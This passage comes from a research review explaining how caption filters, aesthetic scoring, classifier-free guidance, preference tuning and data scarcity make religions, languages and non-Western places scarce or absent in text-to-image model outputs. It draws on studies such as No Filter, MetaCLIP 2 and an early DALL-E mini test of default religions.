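Web addresses showed a similar pattern. The country domains with the highest pass rates were mostly Western, and those with the lowest were mostly non-Western. News sites from the United States and Britain passed far more often than those from other countries. Language accounts for a good part of these differences. Among English captions alone, the gap between Western and other countries was smaller, and some non-Western countries had high pass rates.

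The filter slightly favoured some scarce groups. The researchers also took about 11,000 pictures with a single face and classed each face by race, by comparing it with photographs of people who had stated their own race. They classed two thirds of the faces as White. Pictures classed as Black passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian. The filter therefore slightly raised the Black and Latino shares of these pictures, although both groups were much scarcer than White people. Exclusion amplification is well supported for languages, but it does not happen to every scarce group.

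These labels are rough. The face comparison used CLIP itself, so it reflects how CLIP groups faces. On photographs with known answers, it was right 90.6 percent of the time, but only 65 percent of the time for Latina women. In the caption search, "black" and "white" mostly described clothes, so the researchers left those words out of the analysis.

A difference in pass rates also doesn't prove that CLIP would reject the same picture if it showed someone from another group, because some groups' pictures may come from websites with better alt text. The dataset loses the pictures either way, but a fairer filter would not fix poor captions.

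### What the audit found about religion

Hong and colleagues took their identity words from an earlier study of text filters, and the only religious words on that list refer to Christians, Jews and Muslims. The audit therefore has no pass rate for captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Sikhs. All the words are English, so the audit doesn't cover Arabic or Urdu captions about mosques either. Given the results for language, the filter probably removes many of those.

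The clearest religious result is that captions containing both "European" and "Christian" passed the CLIP filter relatively often, while those containing both "Asian" and "Christian" passed relatively rarely. CLIP may have learned to associate Christianity with Europe and therefore give lower scores to pictures of, say, a Korean congregation. But the researchers reported any combination that occurred at least ten times in the raw data, so a few unusual websites could have produced the difference.

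### Safety filters and aesthetic filters

The CLIP filter is one of several. DataComp's developers first ran classifiers to remove sexual and abusive images and text. They had good reason to, since researchers later found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B. But the classifiers missed a lot. Hong and colleagues looked at about 4,000 captions from websites in categories such as pornography and violence and found that 211 were still sexually explicit.

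Safety filters can also remove harmless material about particular groups, though the evidence for this comes mainly from text. Hong and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dodge, Sap and colleagues of C4, a large collection of web text. C4's developers had deleted pages containing words on a blocklist, and pages that mentioned marginalised groups were more likely to be removed. Hong and colleagues also cite research showing that hate-speech detectors more often flagged text written by African Americans as offensive. Such a filter could flag a caption about an attack on a synagogue as easily as an antisemitic caption. It is unknown whether this happens often enough to change a faith's share of an image dataset, because the audit started after the safety filters had run.

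Taylor and colleagues examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, an aesthetic filter that uses CLIP's numbers for a picture to predict how people would rate it from 1 to 10. Fewer of its top-rated pictures than expected have captions mentioning Jews or Muslims. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with this filter.

The ratings behind the predictor came from a narrow group of people. About 60 percent of the pictures used to train it came from an English-language photography contest website. Another 34 percent were AI-generated pictures rated by enthusiasts, and the 50 most active raters supplied 87 percent of those ratings. The collection's documentation assumes that most of the raters lived in the United States and Europe. LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built the predictor alone and chose how to combine the sources partly by his own taste.

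Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 249,351 pictures of works in the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York to see how it scores art from different cultures. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common cutoff for high quality, and all of these showed works by Western or Japanese artists. None of the 13,054 pictures of Islamic art or the 6,191 from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania reached that cutoff.

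None of the museum's 30,011 Greek and Roman pictures or the 6,887 from its medieval department reached 6.5 either, so prejudice against particular cultures cannot be the whole explanation. The predictor gives its highest scores to realistic paintings and photographs of landscapes, cities and people, and low scores to photographs of objects. A tradition whose sacred art consists mainly of carvings, vessels or masks will still lose more pictures than one known for oil paintings.

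Dataset builders still use aesthetic scores. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) describes a newer dataset selected from about 39 million LAION pictures, partly by aesthetic score. Low-scoring pictures include drab ones and ones full of text, while high-scoring pictures look artistic or professional. A snapshot from a cheap phone seldom looks professional, so it may be left out even if it is the only picture of a local festival.

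### Training with and without the English filter

Pass rates show which pictures filters remove. To find out how removing them affects a model, Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024), in *No Filter*, trained SigLIP models, a CLIP-type recognition model, on three versions of a large Google web dataset of pictures paired with captions. The first version kept only pairs with English captions, the second kept pairs in all languages, and the third had the same pictures as the second but with every caption machine-translated into English. They trained three models on each version and showed each model 10 billion pairs.

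The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. The first four tests use pictures from many countries, and the last two use mostly Western pictures.

| Test | English only | Global | Global, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street (household objects in 63 countries) | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| Google Landmarks (884 landmarks in 84 countries) | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 |
| GeoDE (common objects from six world regions) | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 |
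| MaRVL (concepts chosen by speakers of five languages) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 70.0 |
| ImageNet (object categories) | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
| COCO (finding the caption for a picture) | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 |

The English-only models do worst on all four international tests and best on both Western ones. With the translated version, most of the international scores are only 1 to 2 points higher, but the landmark score is 5.6 points higher. The landmark difference is probably larger because a model can learn what a stove is from any country's pictures but needs pictures of a particular building to recognise it. An English-only model labelled the cathedral of São Paulo as the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal, and the Milad Tower in Tehran as Toronto's CN Tower.

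Average scores also don't show which groups benefit. On Dollar Street, the English-only models recognised 62.4 percent of objects in the richest homes and 29.9 percent in the poorest, a gap of 32.5 points. With translated global data, the gap shrank to 27.4 points. In the MaRVL test, scores rose for Indonesian, Turkish and Chinese concepts but stayed about the same for Tamil and Swahili ones. Perhaps the web has too few pictures with Tamil or Swahili captions for removing a language filter to make much difference.

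Pouget and colleagues also gave each model's image network up to 25 example pictures per country and tested how often it could identify the country in other GeoDE pictures. Accuracy was 23 percent after English-only training and 37 percent after global training. The English-only models had apparently not learned many of the visual details that distinguish one country from another.

The results on ImageNet and COCO help explain why the English filter became standard. Developers who judged their data by these two tests would have concluded that the filter improved the model. Training on both kinds of data avoided most of the trade-off. A model trained on translated global data for five sixths of its training and English data for the rest scored 45.9 percent on landmarks, about 2 points more than the English-only models, and about the same as them on ImageNet. A model trained on equal amounts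 of both throughout scored 48.3 percent on landmarks and lost less than a point on ImageNet.

All of these models recognise pictures rather than generate them. A model that cannot tell two cathedrals apart has probably not learned enough to guide a good drawing of either, but the experiments did not test this.

### Filtering after translation

Developers may still have good reason to discard some pairs. Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison with a quality filter that discarded about 60 percent of the data, and found the same pattern. They trained the filter on global data so that it could properly score captions in other languages. According to Hong and colleagues, DataComp's developers got their best results on standard tests with a method that included CLIP filtering.

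To keep the benefits of filtering without favouring English, Nguyen and colleagues translated the captions of 128 million raw image-caption pairs from DataComp into English before filtering them. English captions make up about a third of the raw pairs but, without translation, dominate the best-scoring ones. After translation, pairs with captions originally in other languages made up most of the best-scoring pairs.

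A model trained on this selection scored 32.9 percent on ImageNet, compared with 31.6 percent for one trained on an equally large selection of untranslated pairs. In a closer comparison on GeoDE, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on average and by 5.5 for Africa, the largest gain of any region. The researchers showed that the new pictures were responsible by keeping the original selection and only translating its captions, which lowered the ImageNet score to 30.4 percent.

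The African gain is surprising because few of the added captions were in African languages, and many more were in European ones. Some of these may have been French or Portuguese captions for pictures of Africa, although the study did not check this. Machine translation also loses some of a caption's meaning. If a translator turned the name of a Hindu rite into "ceremony", the picture would stay in the dataset, but its caption would no longer include the name that a user might later put in a prompt.

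More diverse data raised the ImageNet score in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments but lowered it in the *No Filter* experiments. The amount of English data may explain part of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues' best English-only selection had just 16 million pairs, so the model saw each pair about eight times, and new pictures helped more than further repeats. Google's collection was far larger.

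### Pipelines without a CLIP filter

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta for selecting image-text pairs without a CLIP filter or an English filter. The software detects the language of each alt text and looks for words from a list of concepts in that language. The lists come mainly from Wikipedia and cover more than 300 languages. The software then limits the most common concepts. It keeps all the pairs for a concept with fewer matches than a threshold $t$. If a concept has more, it keeps each pair with probability $t$ divided by the number of matches.

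Meta's earlier English dataset had a threshold of 170,000 matches per word. It would keep about one in ten pairs for a word with 1.7 million matches, and every pair for a festival with 5,000. In a small language, even the most common words might fall below that threshold, so all their pairs would stay in and crowd out the rare ones. Chuang and colleagues therefore set a separate threshold for each language so that rare concepts always account for 6 percent of the matches.

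This removes the penalty for captions that CLIP cannot read, but the lists, like OpenAI's search terms, can still miss a local deity with no Wikipedia article in any language. Limiting common concepts within each language also does not give each language the same amount of data.

The largest model trained this way scored 81.3 percent on ImageNet, compared with 80.5 for its English-only counterpart. A smaller model still did worse with worldwide data than with English data alone. Chuang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off arises when a model is too small or is trained on too few pairs. They increased the number of training pairs in proportion to the added data, while Pouget and colleagues had kept it fixed, so every non-English pair replaced an English one.

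Not every developer has moved in this direction. According to Chuang and colleagues, 90 percent of the training data for SigLIP 2, a 2025 Google model, was in English. And even with worldwide data, MetaCLIP 2 works better in some languages than in others. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* (2026) reports that the model picked the right caption for a picture from a large set 79.8 percent of the time in languages with plenty of training data, 44.1 percent in five languages with little, and 22.1 percent in Swahili, one of those five.

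When the researchers replaced part of the model's internal encoding of a Swahili caption with that of an English one, the Swahili figure rose to 69.1 percent. The weakness therefore seems to come mostly from how the model processes Swahili text, and much less from what it has learned about the pictures. A developer who used MetaCLIP 2 as a filter would probably still discard many accurate Swahili captions.

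## How does scarcity in the data become absence in the output?

African countries account for 3.8 percent of the located captions in the English datasets that Basu and colleagues audited. If a text-to-image model copied that share, African scenes would be uncommon in its images but would still appear. A small share can fall to zero when a user sees only a few images, when developers sharpen the model's output, or when the model has too few examples of a group to learn what it looks like.

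### Small shares in small batches

The images for an open prompt $c$ come from a mixture of groups:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_g \pi_g(c)\, p_g(x \mid c)$$

Here $\pi_g(c)$ is the share of images the model has learned to give group $g$ for prompt $c$, and $p_g(x \mid c)$ is the distribution of images it makes of that group. If $\pi_g(c)$ is tiny, the group is absent by default. If the images drawn from $p_g$ do not look like the group, it is absent even when requested. If $p_g$ contains only a few kinds of image, the group is flattened. The shares depend on the wording of the prompt, so they change when a product uses a language model to rewrite the prompt before generating the image.

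Suppose a model gave Africa exactly 3.8 percent of its images for "a house", and a user asked for four. The chance that none of them shows an African house is

$$(1 - 0.038)^4 \approx 0.86$$

so about 86 percent of such batches would contain no African house. A user would have to generate 18 images for a better-than-even chance of seeing one.

Even a model that placed 19 percent of its houses in Africa, matching the continent's share of the world's population, would show no African house in 43 percent of four-image batches. Over 1,000 batches, however, the model with the 3.8 percent share would produce about 152 African houses. Small batches can therefore explain why one user never sees a group, but not why the group is missing from hundreds of images.

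### Guidance

Developers rarely let a model generate images in exactly the proportions it has learned. The usual adjustment is classifier-free guidance, which makes images follow the prompt more closely. During training, the software sometimes leaves out the caption, so the network learns to predict noise both with a text and without one. During generation, it makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference between them. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, write this as

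$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing) + w\,\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing)\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\varnothing$ stands for an empty prompt and $w$ is the strength of the guidance. At $w = 1$ the result is the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher values give images that match the prompt better but vary less.

A toy calculation illustrates the effect. If two groups have shares of 90 and 10 percent, cubing the shares gives 0.729 and 0.001. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become about 99.9 and 0.1 percent, so the smaller group falls from one image in ten to about one in 700.

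Real guidance is more complicated. In theory, it moves the output towards a distribution proportional to $p(x)\,p(c \mid x)^w$, where $p(x)$ describes the images the model makes without a prompt and $p(c \mid x)$ is how well the prompt fits an image. If the prompt fits all images of a group equally well, the group's share after guidance is proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_g(c)^w}{b_g^{\,w-1}}$$

where $b_g$ is its share of the images made without a prompt. The effect of guidance then depends on how common the group was to begin with. The table takes two groups and follows the scarcer one.

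| Share with no prompt | Share with the prompt, w = 1 | Share with the prompt, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3% | 10% | 59% |

Simple cubing is correct only in the top row, where the two groups are equally common without a prompt. Guidance doesn't change the scarcer group's share if that group is just as scarce without the prompt, and it raises the share if the prompt makes the group more likely.

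So guidance pushes a group out only if the prompt fits that group worse than it fits the others. This can happen when captions name some groups more often than others. Suppose a dataset has nine church weddings for every Sikh wedding, and the caption says only "wedding" for 90 percent of the church weddings but for 20 percent of the Sikh ones. Among the images with these plain captions, church weddings outnumber Sikh ones by about 40 to 1. At $w = 3$, the 4.5-fold difference in plain captioning is cubed, and the ratio in the generated images rises to about 820 to 1.

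These figures are still idealised, because the formula describes noisy images at a single noise level and assumes that the network's predictions are exact. Finding out what guidance does to a real model requires experiments.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, trained small models on data with a known skew. One dataset consisted of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with a colour assigned to each digit. In one version, 90 percent of the pictures had the assigned colour. In a dataset of faces, most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men. Strong guidance made the generated images more skewed than the training data, while weak guidance with fewer denoising steps made them less skewed. The models were not retrained between settings, so the settings alone caused the difference.

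The number of steps also affected the skew in Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9 percent with few steps to 98.7 percent with many, so women's share fell by about three quarters. An automatic measure of image quality stopped improving long before the skew stopped growing, so a developer could use fewer steps to limit the skew and lose little quality. Roos and colleagues suspect that taking a few coarse steps introduces errors that push some images away from the most common result.

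An audit's findings at one guidance strength may therefore not hold at another, and a remedy may not work at both. Rahman and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues showing that a method that balances the output at one strength can fail at others. Measuring a group's share to within 5 percentage points at ten strengths, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 1,200 images per strength under the error bound that Rahman and colleagues use. Even that margin is too wide for a group with a share of 3.8 percent, because the result would be compatible with zero.

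### Tuning a model to people's preferences

Developers can also reduce variety by tuning a trained model to please people. Raters compare pairs of images, and a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the generator so that its images get higher predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the ideal case, the tuned model follows

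$$p_{\text{new}}(x \mid c) \propto p(x \mid c)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the predicted rating of an image and $\beta$ sets how strong the penalty is.

Suppose the groups again have shares of 90 and 10 percent, and images of the larger group score higher by an amount equal to $\beta$. Tuning multiplies the larger group's odds by $e$, about 2.7, and the smaller group's share drops to 3.9 percent. If the gap in ratings is twice as large, the share drops to 1.5 percent. Raters who don't dislike the smaller group may still score its images lower because they prefer polished images, and the model's images of that group may be less polished, since it learned from fewer and poorer pictures.

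The same formula applies within a group. If one kind of Hindu temple gets the highest ratings, tuning will make the other kinds rarer, even if the share of Hindu temples stays the same.

Tuning can also help a scarce group if raters like images of it, much as the aesthetic filter that Taylor and colleagues examined favoured captions that mention Hindus and Buddhists. Whether tuning helps or hurts a group depends on who the raters are and what the rating model has learned. The Human Preference Score, which Roos and colleagues used to measure quality, is a version of CLIP trained further on people's choices, so it may have inherited some of CLIP's gaps. All this follows from the formula, but how much preference tuning changes the shares of religions or countries in practice needs to be measured.

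### How many pictures does a model need?

In the cases so far, the model could depict the group. If a model has seen too few pictures of something, it may fail to depict it even when the prompt names it. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of training images a model needs to produce a recognisable likeness of a person or an artist's style, called the imitation threshold. The paper is mainly concerned with copyright and privacy, where a recognisable likeness is a problem, whereas for a scarce group it is the goal.

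The direct way to find the threshold would be to train many copies of a model, each with a different number of pictures of the same person. Verma and colleagues estimated that this would cost about 10 million dollars, so they instead used existing models and compared people who appear in different numbers of training pictures.

The researchers chose 400 each of celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For each name, they searched the training captions and used recognition software to check whether the person or style was in the picture. On average, only 60 percent of the pictures showed the person or style named in the caption. They then generated 1,000 images per name and measured how closely these resembled the most similar training pictures. They sorted the names by number of training pictures and used a statistical program to find the first point at which the average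 resemblance jumped. The table gives that point for each model.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model (LAION-400M) | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

Fifteen participants rated images of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of whether the likeness succeeded matched the software's threshold in 82.5 percent of cases.

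Verma and colleagues tested each of the three assumptions behind the method. One is that two people with the same number of training pictures are about equally easy to learn. On average, names whose counts differed by fewer than ten did get almost the same resemblance score.

They also assume that nothing else explains the link between the number of training pictures of a person and how closely the generated images resemble that person. To check this, they chose ten politicians who became well known only after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. They then trained the model further on between 50 and 800 pictures of each, mixed with 10,000 other pictures. With 250 pictures, the resemblance reached the level typical of names above the threshold. The main method had estimated this model's threshold at 234 pictures.

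This evidence is causal because the researchers themselves changed the number of pictures. But 250 pictures among about 10,000 are a far larger share than 250 among the 2.3 billion of the original training, so the close agreement may be partly luck. The resemblance also rose gradually, from 0.07 with 50 pictures to 0.21 with 200, 0.26 with 250 and 0.31 with 500. The threshold therefore looks more like the point where the score passes a chosen cutoff than a sudden change.

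The remaining assumption, that every picture of a person helps equally, may be wrong. Verma and colleagues trained the model on 20 random selections of 400 pictures per politician, and the scores hardly varied. This shows that one large random selection is about as good as another, but individual pictures could still differ in usefulness, since good and bad ones average out in a selection of 400. One of their exceptions is Cacee Cobb, an American celebrity whom the model depicts poorly even though the dataset has 706 pictures of her. She is alone in only six of them.

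### From faces to festivals

The threshold is relevant to why models fail to show things that users ask for, not to why models leave things out by default. The closest parallel to a single face is a single local deity or festival. Participants in *Going PLACES* who asked for Boyakonda Gangamma got pictures of unrelated people. The deity may have had too few training pictures to reach such a threshold, although nobody has counted them. Politicians had about twice as many pictures of themselves alone as celebrities did, and Verma and colleagues think this is why politicians' thresholds were lower. A local deity or festival could need more pictures than a politician, since festival pictures, for example, show crowds and many other things besides the rite itself.

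Spelling could matter too. Only 172 pictures of the actress Thandiwe Newton had that name in their captions, but the model depicted her well because another 12,177 used the spelling "Thandie", which its text encoder treats as nearly the same. The encoder might not do this for a festival whose name is quite different in Tamil, Hindi and English, so pictures captioned with one name might help little when a prompt uses another.

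No single threshold applies to a whole religion or country. Hinduism, for example, includes thousands of deities, rites and buildings, some common in the data and others almost missing. Models can also use what they learn from related pictures. Basu and colleagues found only 144 pictures of Moroccan kitchens in Re-LAION2B-en, fewer than any threshold in the table, but a model trained on that dataset has also been trained on a vast number of other kitchens and may have learned what Moroccan tiles look like from pictures of hotels. It could combine these into a plausible image, though a Moroccan might not recognise it as a kitchen from home.

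The numbers can't be assumed to apply to current systems. Verma and colleagues studied four early open models and warn that larger models, or ones trained on more data, may need more or fewer pictures.

### Ten times the pictures for the same gain

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked at a much wider range of things. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, from the tench, a fish, to the abbey, and counted the training pairs where both the picture and its caption contained each concept. They then compared the counts with the performance of 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models. Performance rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

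$$\text{performance} \approx a + b \log_{10}(\text{number of pairs})$$

Every tenfold increase in pictures brings the same gain, $b$. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 adds 5 points, the next 5 points take another 9,000 pictures, and the 5 after that another 90,000. Adding a few pictures therefore helps a scarce concept much more than a common one, but catching up completely takes many more. American kitchens outnumber Moroccan ones by 214 to 1 in Re-LAION2B-en, a gap of about $2.3b$.

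The counts were not assigned at random, so other differences between common and rare concepts could explain part of the pattern. Common concepts may have clearer captions, for example, or training pictures that look more like the test pictures. Udandarao and colleagues tested the second possibility by removing the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures from a dataset of 200 million and training a new CLIP model on the rest. The new model performed much worse, but the link between frequency and performance remained. The pattern also held when all the training pictures and captions were synthetic.

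The evidence is weaker for image generation than for recognition. The researchers judged generated images mainly by automatic scores for attractiveness and for how well they matched the prompt, as measured by CLIP. A beautiful image of the wrong temple would get a high score for attractiveness. CLIP itself has learned less about rare concepts, so it may give a low score to a correct image of one. Human ratings showed similar trends, which makes it unlikely that the whole pattern comes from the scoring software. But the raters judged the same two qualities, and a general rater may not know what a particular rite should look like.

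For religions and places, the law gives reason to expect worse results for rare subjects, but it doesn't reliably estimate how much worse. One of the 17 recognition tests covers countries, but the published trend averages all 17. The trend also treats each concept as one item, whereas "Nigeria" covers everything from oil platforms to weddings. A dataset can contain many pictures of a country but almost none of its village shrines.

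Web datasets contain a long tail of such rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues found that the same concepts tend to be rare in every dataset they examined, even though developers had collected and filtered the pictures differently. Recognition models trained on private datasets also did markedly worse on a test of rare concepts than on ordinary tests.

### Realistic images that cover very little

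A model may produce a convincing image of a place but produce almost the same one every time. Basu and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion 1.3. For each of their 20 things in each country, they generated 250 images with prompts such as "photo of a house in India" and compared these with training pictures that had short captions. The training pictures were on average 2.7 times as varied as the generated ones, as measured by the Vendi score.

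They then measured realism and coverage separately. The software turns each image into a list of numbers and draws a neighbourhood around it that extends to the few most similar images in the same set, real or generated. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within a real image's neighbourhood, and recall is the share of real images that fall within a generated image's neighbourhood. A model that produced 250 realistic but nearly identical Indian houses would have high precision and very low recall.

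Stable Diffusion 1.3 came close to this, with moderate to high precision and near-zero recall. The cars it generated for India, for instance, looked old and battered, while the real pictures showed cars of all kinds.

Recall was near zero on every continent, including North America, where pictures are abundant, so scarcity cannot be the main cause. One likely cause is guidance, which reduces variety everywhere. Another is the prompts, which mention only a thing and a country. The model often produced a close-up of the thing, while web pictures show it in many settings. The low recall therefore reflects a general tendency of early text-to-image models.

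Equally narrow images can affect groups differently. If a model shows only one sort of American house, most users have seen plenty of other images of American houses that correct the impression, but they may have seen no other images of houses in a country they have never visited. The narrow image may also be less flattering for some countries than for others. Basu and colleagues, for example, did not find battered cars among the images for the United States.

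Recall also measures the model only against its training data. If web pictures of a country leave out most of its towns and peoples, a model could have perfect recall and still leave them out.

### Do models exaggerate what the data contain?

Many researchers have reported that image generators amplify bias, meaning that their output is more skewed than their training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked why this should happen, given that training rewards a model for matching the data. They studied gender in 62 occupations, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 and the LAION captions. For each occupation, they calculated

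$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures. If 25 percent of the engineers in training are women and 10 percent of the generated ones, then $A$ is 15 points.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 seemed to amplify the gender skew by 12.57 points on average when its images were compared with a random selection of all captions that mention the occupation. But almost 60 percent of the captions stated the person's gender, and the prompts never did. The captions also stated it unevenly, for 68 percent of female mechanics and 30 percent of male ones. If women made up a quarter of all pictured mechanics, they would make up only about 13 percent of those whose captions leave gender out. A model that reproduced that 13 percent would seem to have nearly halved women's share when compared with all the captions.

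Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions more like the prompts. They left out captions that mention gender, chose captions with wording close to the prompts, or did both. In a further test, they used the training captions as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Random captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
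| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions chosen in both ways | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification, because many of those captions state the gender and the model only has to follow them. For captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points. A small part of the amplification remained unexplained after all these corrections, and it differed between prompts. "A portrait photo of an attorney" gave mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" gave mostly women.

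These results change the explanation more than the outcome. A user who asks for an engineer still gets few women, whether the model exaggerated the skew or learned it from the plain captions, but the remedy depends on the cause. If captions are the cause, developers could rewrite them, as Seshadri and colleagues suggest, to read more like the prompts people type. The results also show that the toy calculation for guidance overstates the effect, at least for gender. Cubing shares of 75 and 25 percent would give about 96 and 4, a change of 21 points, and Stable Diffusion normally runs with guidance well above $w = 1$.

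The same explanation probably applies to faiths. If captions name a minority faith more often than the majority one, a count of all wedding pictures will overstate how often the minority faith's weddings are captioned simply "wedding". Places of worship are harder to analyse. Captions are more likely to say "church" or "mosque" than "place of worship", so there may be few plain captions to compare. The output then depends on what the model's text encoder associates with the phrase. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use CLIP's encoder, and Seshadri and colleagues could not separate its influence from that of the image data.

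Researchers still disagree about whether models amplify the skews in their training data. Roos and colleagues accept that the mismatch between captions and prompts accounts for much of the apparent amplification. They add that "amplification" means little unless researchers state the baseline, because several earlier studies compared generated images with real-world statistics instead of the training data. Their experiments show that the same model can amplify or reduce a skew depending on its settings. Rahman and colleagues still describe generated images as generally more skewed than the training data. Both could be right if amplification is common at the settings people use but doesn't occur at every setting.

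### What experiments with the training data add

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) avoids the problem of captions by studying models that take no prompt and produce images like those they were trained on, which were celebrity faces in one dataset and fashion photographs in the other. The shares of different attributes shifted only a little between training data and output. The shifts were larger in small diffusion models and in BigGAN, an older type of generator, than in large diffusion models, although image quality was about equal by standard measures. This fits the view that a well-trained model roughly reproduces the proportions in its data and that much of the distortion comes from captions, prompts and settings. However, software assigned the attribute labels, and neither dataset resembles the whole web.

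Of the experiments described here, the one by Verma and colleagues comes closest to showing directly that more pictures of something make it recognisable, but it started from an already trained model and used faces. Roos and colleagues controlled the skew of their training data, but mainly to study settings, and their models were small. Pouget and colleagues trained models from scratch, but only for recognition.

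Researchers could test this directly by training the same text-to-image model several times on datasets that differ only in how many pictures they contain of, for example, Sikh weddings. They could then see how many pictures it takes for the model to produce recognisable Sikh weddings on request, and how many for it to start producing them when the prompt is just "wedding". None of these experiments does this for a religion or a country, so the evidence linking a group's share of the data to its share of the images still comes largely from correlations, small models and studies of gender.

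## Which religions appear when the prompt names none?

The simplest way to learn which religion a model shows by default is to ask for a religious person without naming a religion and count which religions appear. On 25 August 2022, a group of philosophers and computer scientists did this with DALL-E mini, an open model trained on about 15 million captioned pictures. This seems to have been the first direct test. They had preregistered the prediction that Christians would be recognisable in the images more often than members of other religions.

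### Sixty prompts for a small model

The researchers combined five adjectives (devout, holy, pious, religious and spiritual) with twelve nouns, such as "boy", "women", "person" and "people". They generated ten images for each of the 60 prompts, 600 in all. Three of the researchers separately labelled each image Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or indistinct. They chose "indistinct" unless a symbol, a garment or the surroundings made the faith clear. They counted a robe as Muslim in front of a mosque, but not against a blank background.

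The table gives the percentage of images with each label. The last column shows how well the three coders agreed (0 is chance, 1 is perfect).

| Adjective | Christian | Muslim | Hindu | Buddhist | Indistinct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devout | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 | 0.91 |
| Holy | 73 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Pious | 7 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 81 | 0.86 |
| Religious | 32 | 22 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
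| Spiritual | 7 | 0 | 9 | 41 | 44 | 0.45 |

The agreement figures also cover the coders' judgements of gender, which were easier. Agreement on whether an image was indistinct was only 0.35 for "religious" and 0.31 for "spiritual", so the coders often differed over whether they could see any faith in an image. Many of the "spiritual" images showed a glowing figure in the lotus position, which one coder might call Hindu, another Buddhist and a third indistinct.

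The prediction was partly right. Christianity was the most common recognisable religion for "devout", "holy" and "religious", but for "devout" that result comes almost entirely from one prompt, "devout children". Averaged over the five adjectives, about 25 percent of the images looked Christian, and more than half showed no identifiable faith. Christians make up about 31 percent of the world's population by the figure the researchers use, so by that measure the model did not overrepresent them. Christian images were a majority only among those with a recognisable religion, at slightly more than half.

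Muslims are the world's second-largest religious group, but only about 6 percent of the images looked Muslim, and none of the images for "devout" or "spiritual" did. The researchers describe Muslims as the least recognisable group on average. Their own figures put Hindus slightly lower, at about 5 percent, though there are far fewer Hindus than Muslims.

Buddhists made up about 11 percent, more than their numbers would suggest. Most of those images came from the word "spiritual", as did many of the Hindu ones. The researchers thought many of them looked more like Western caricatures than anything Buddhists or Hindus practise, and they suspect that the model learned this style from inspirational memes.

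Small changes in wording could change which religion appeared. Nine of the ten images for "holy person" looked Christian, while nine of the ten for "holy people" looked Muslim, and these were the only Muslim images in the "holy" row. "Holy man" gave only Hindus and "holy men" only Christians. Because images from the same prompt closely resembled each other, the 600 images are much weaker evidence than 600 independent ones, and different nouns could have changed the percentages considerably.

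### Devout pop groups

Many of the images for "devout" and "pious" looked like pop groups, anime characters or photographs from dating profiles. The researchers suggest that these words were rare in the training captions, so the model drew on images of other concepts. Some of those images may have come from jokes. When the researchers searched for "devout men" on a website that finds pictures used to train image generators, they got mostly quotations and memes, some with muscular men. Other images may have come from the related word "devoted", which often describes fans of pop groups.

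This is plausible, since text encoders can treat similar words as nearly the same. It remains a guess because the researchers did not count how often "devout" appears in DALL-E mini's own training captions, or test whether training on more pictures of devout people would stop a model from producing pop groups. If they are right, the high share of indistinct images for "devout" and "pious" occurs because the model learned two rare words poorly, and is little evidence of its default religion.

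The coding scheme also limits what the test could find. It had categories for only four religions, so Jews, Sikhs and followers of Indigenous religions could not be counted even if they appeared. Denominations could not be counted either. In a pilot, the researchers could not tell Protestants from Catholics or Sunnis from Shias in the model's images, which were often blurred or distorted. All the prompts were in English, and the researchers leave open whether Arabic, Farsi or Hindi prompts would have given other results.

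### Churches, old men and monks

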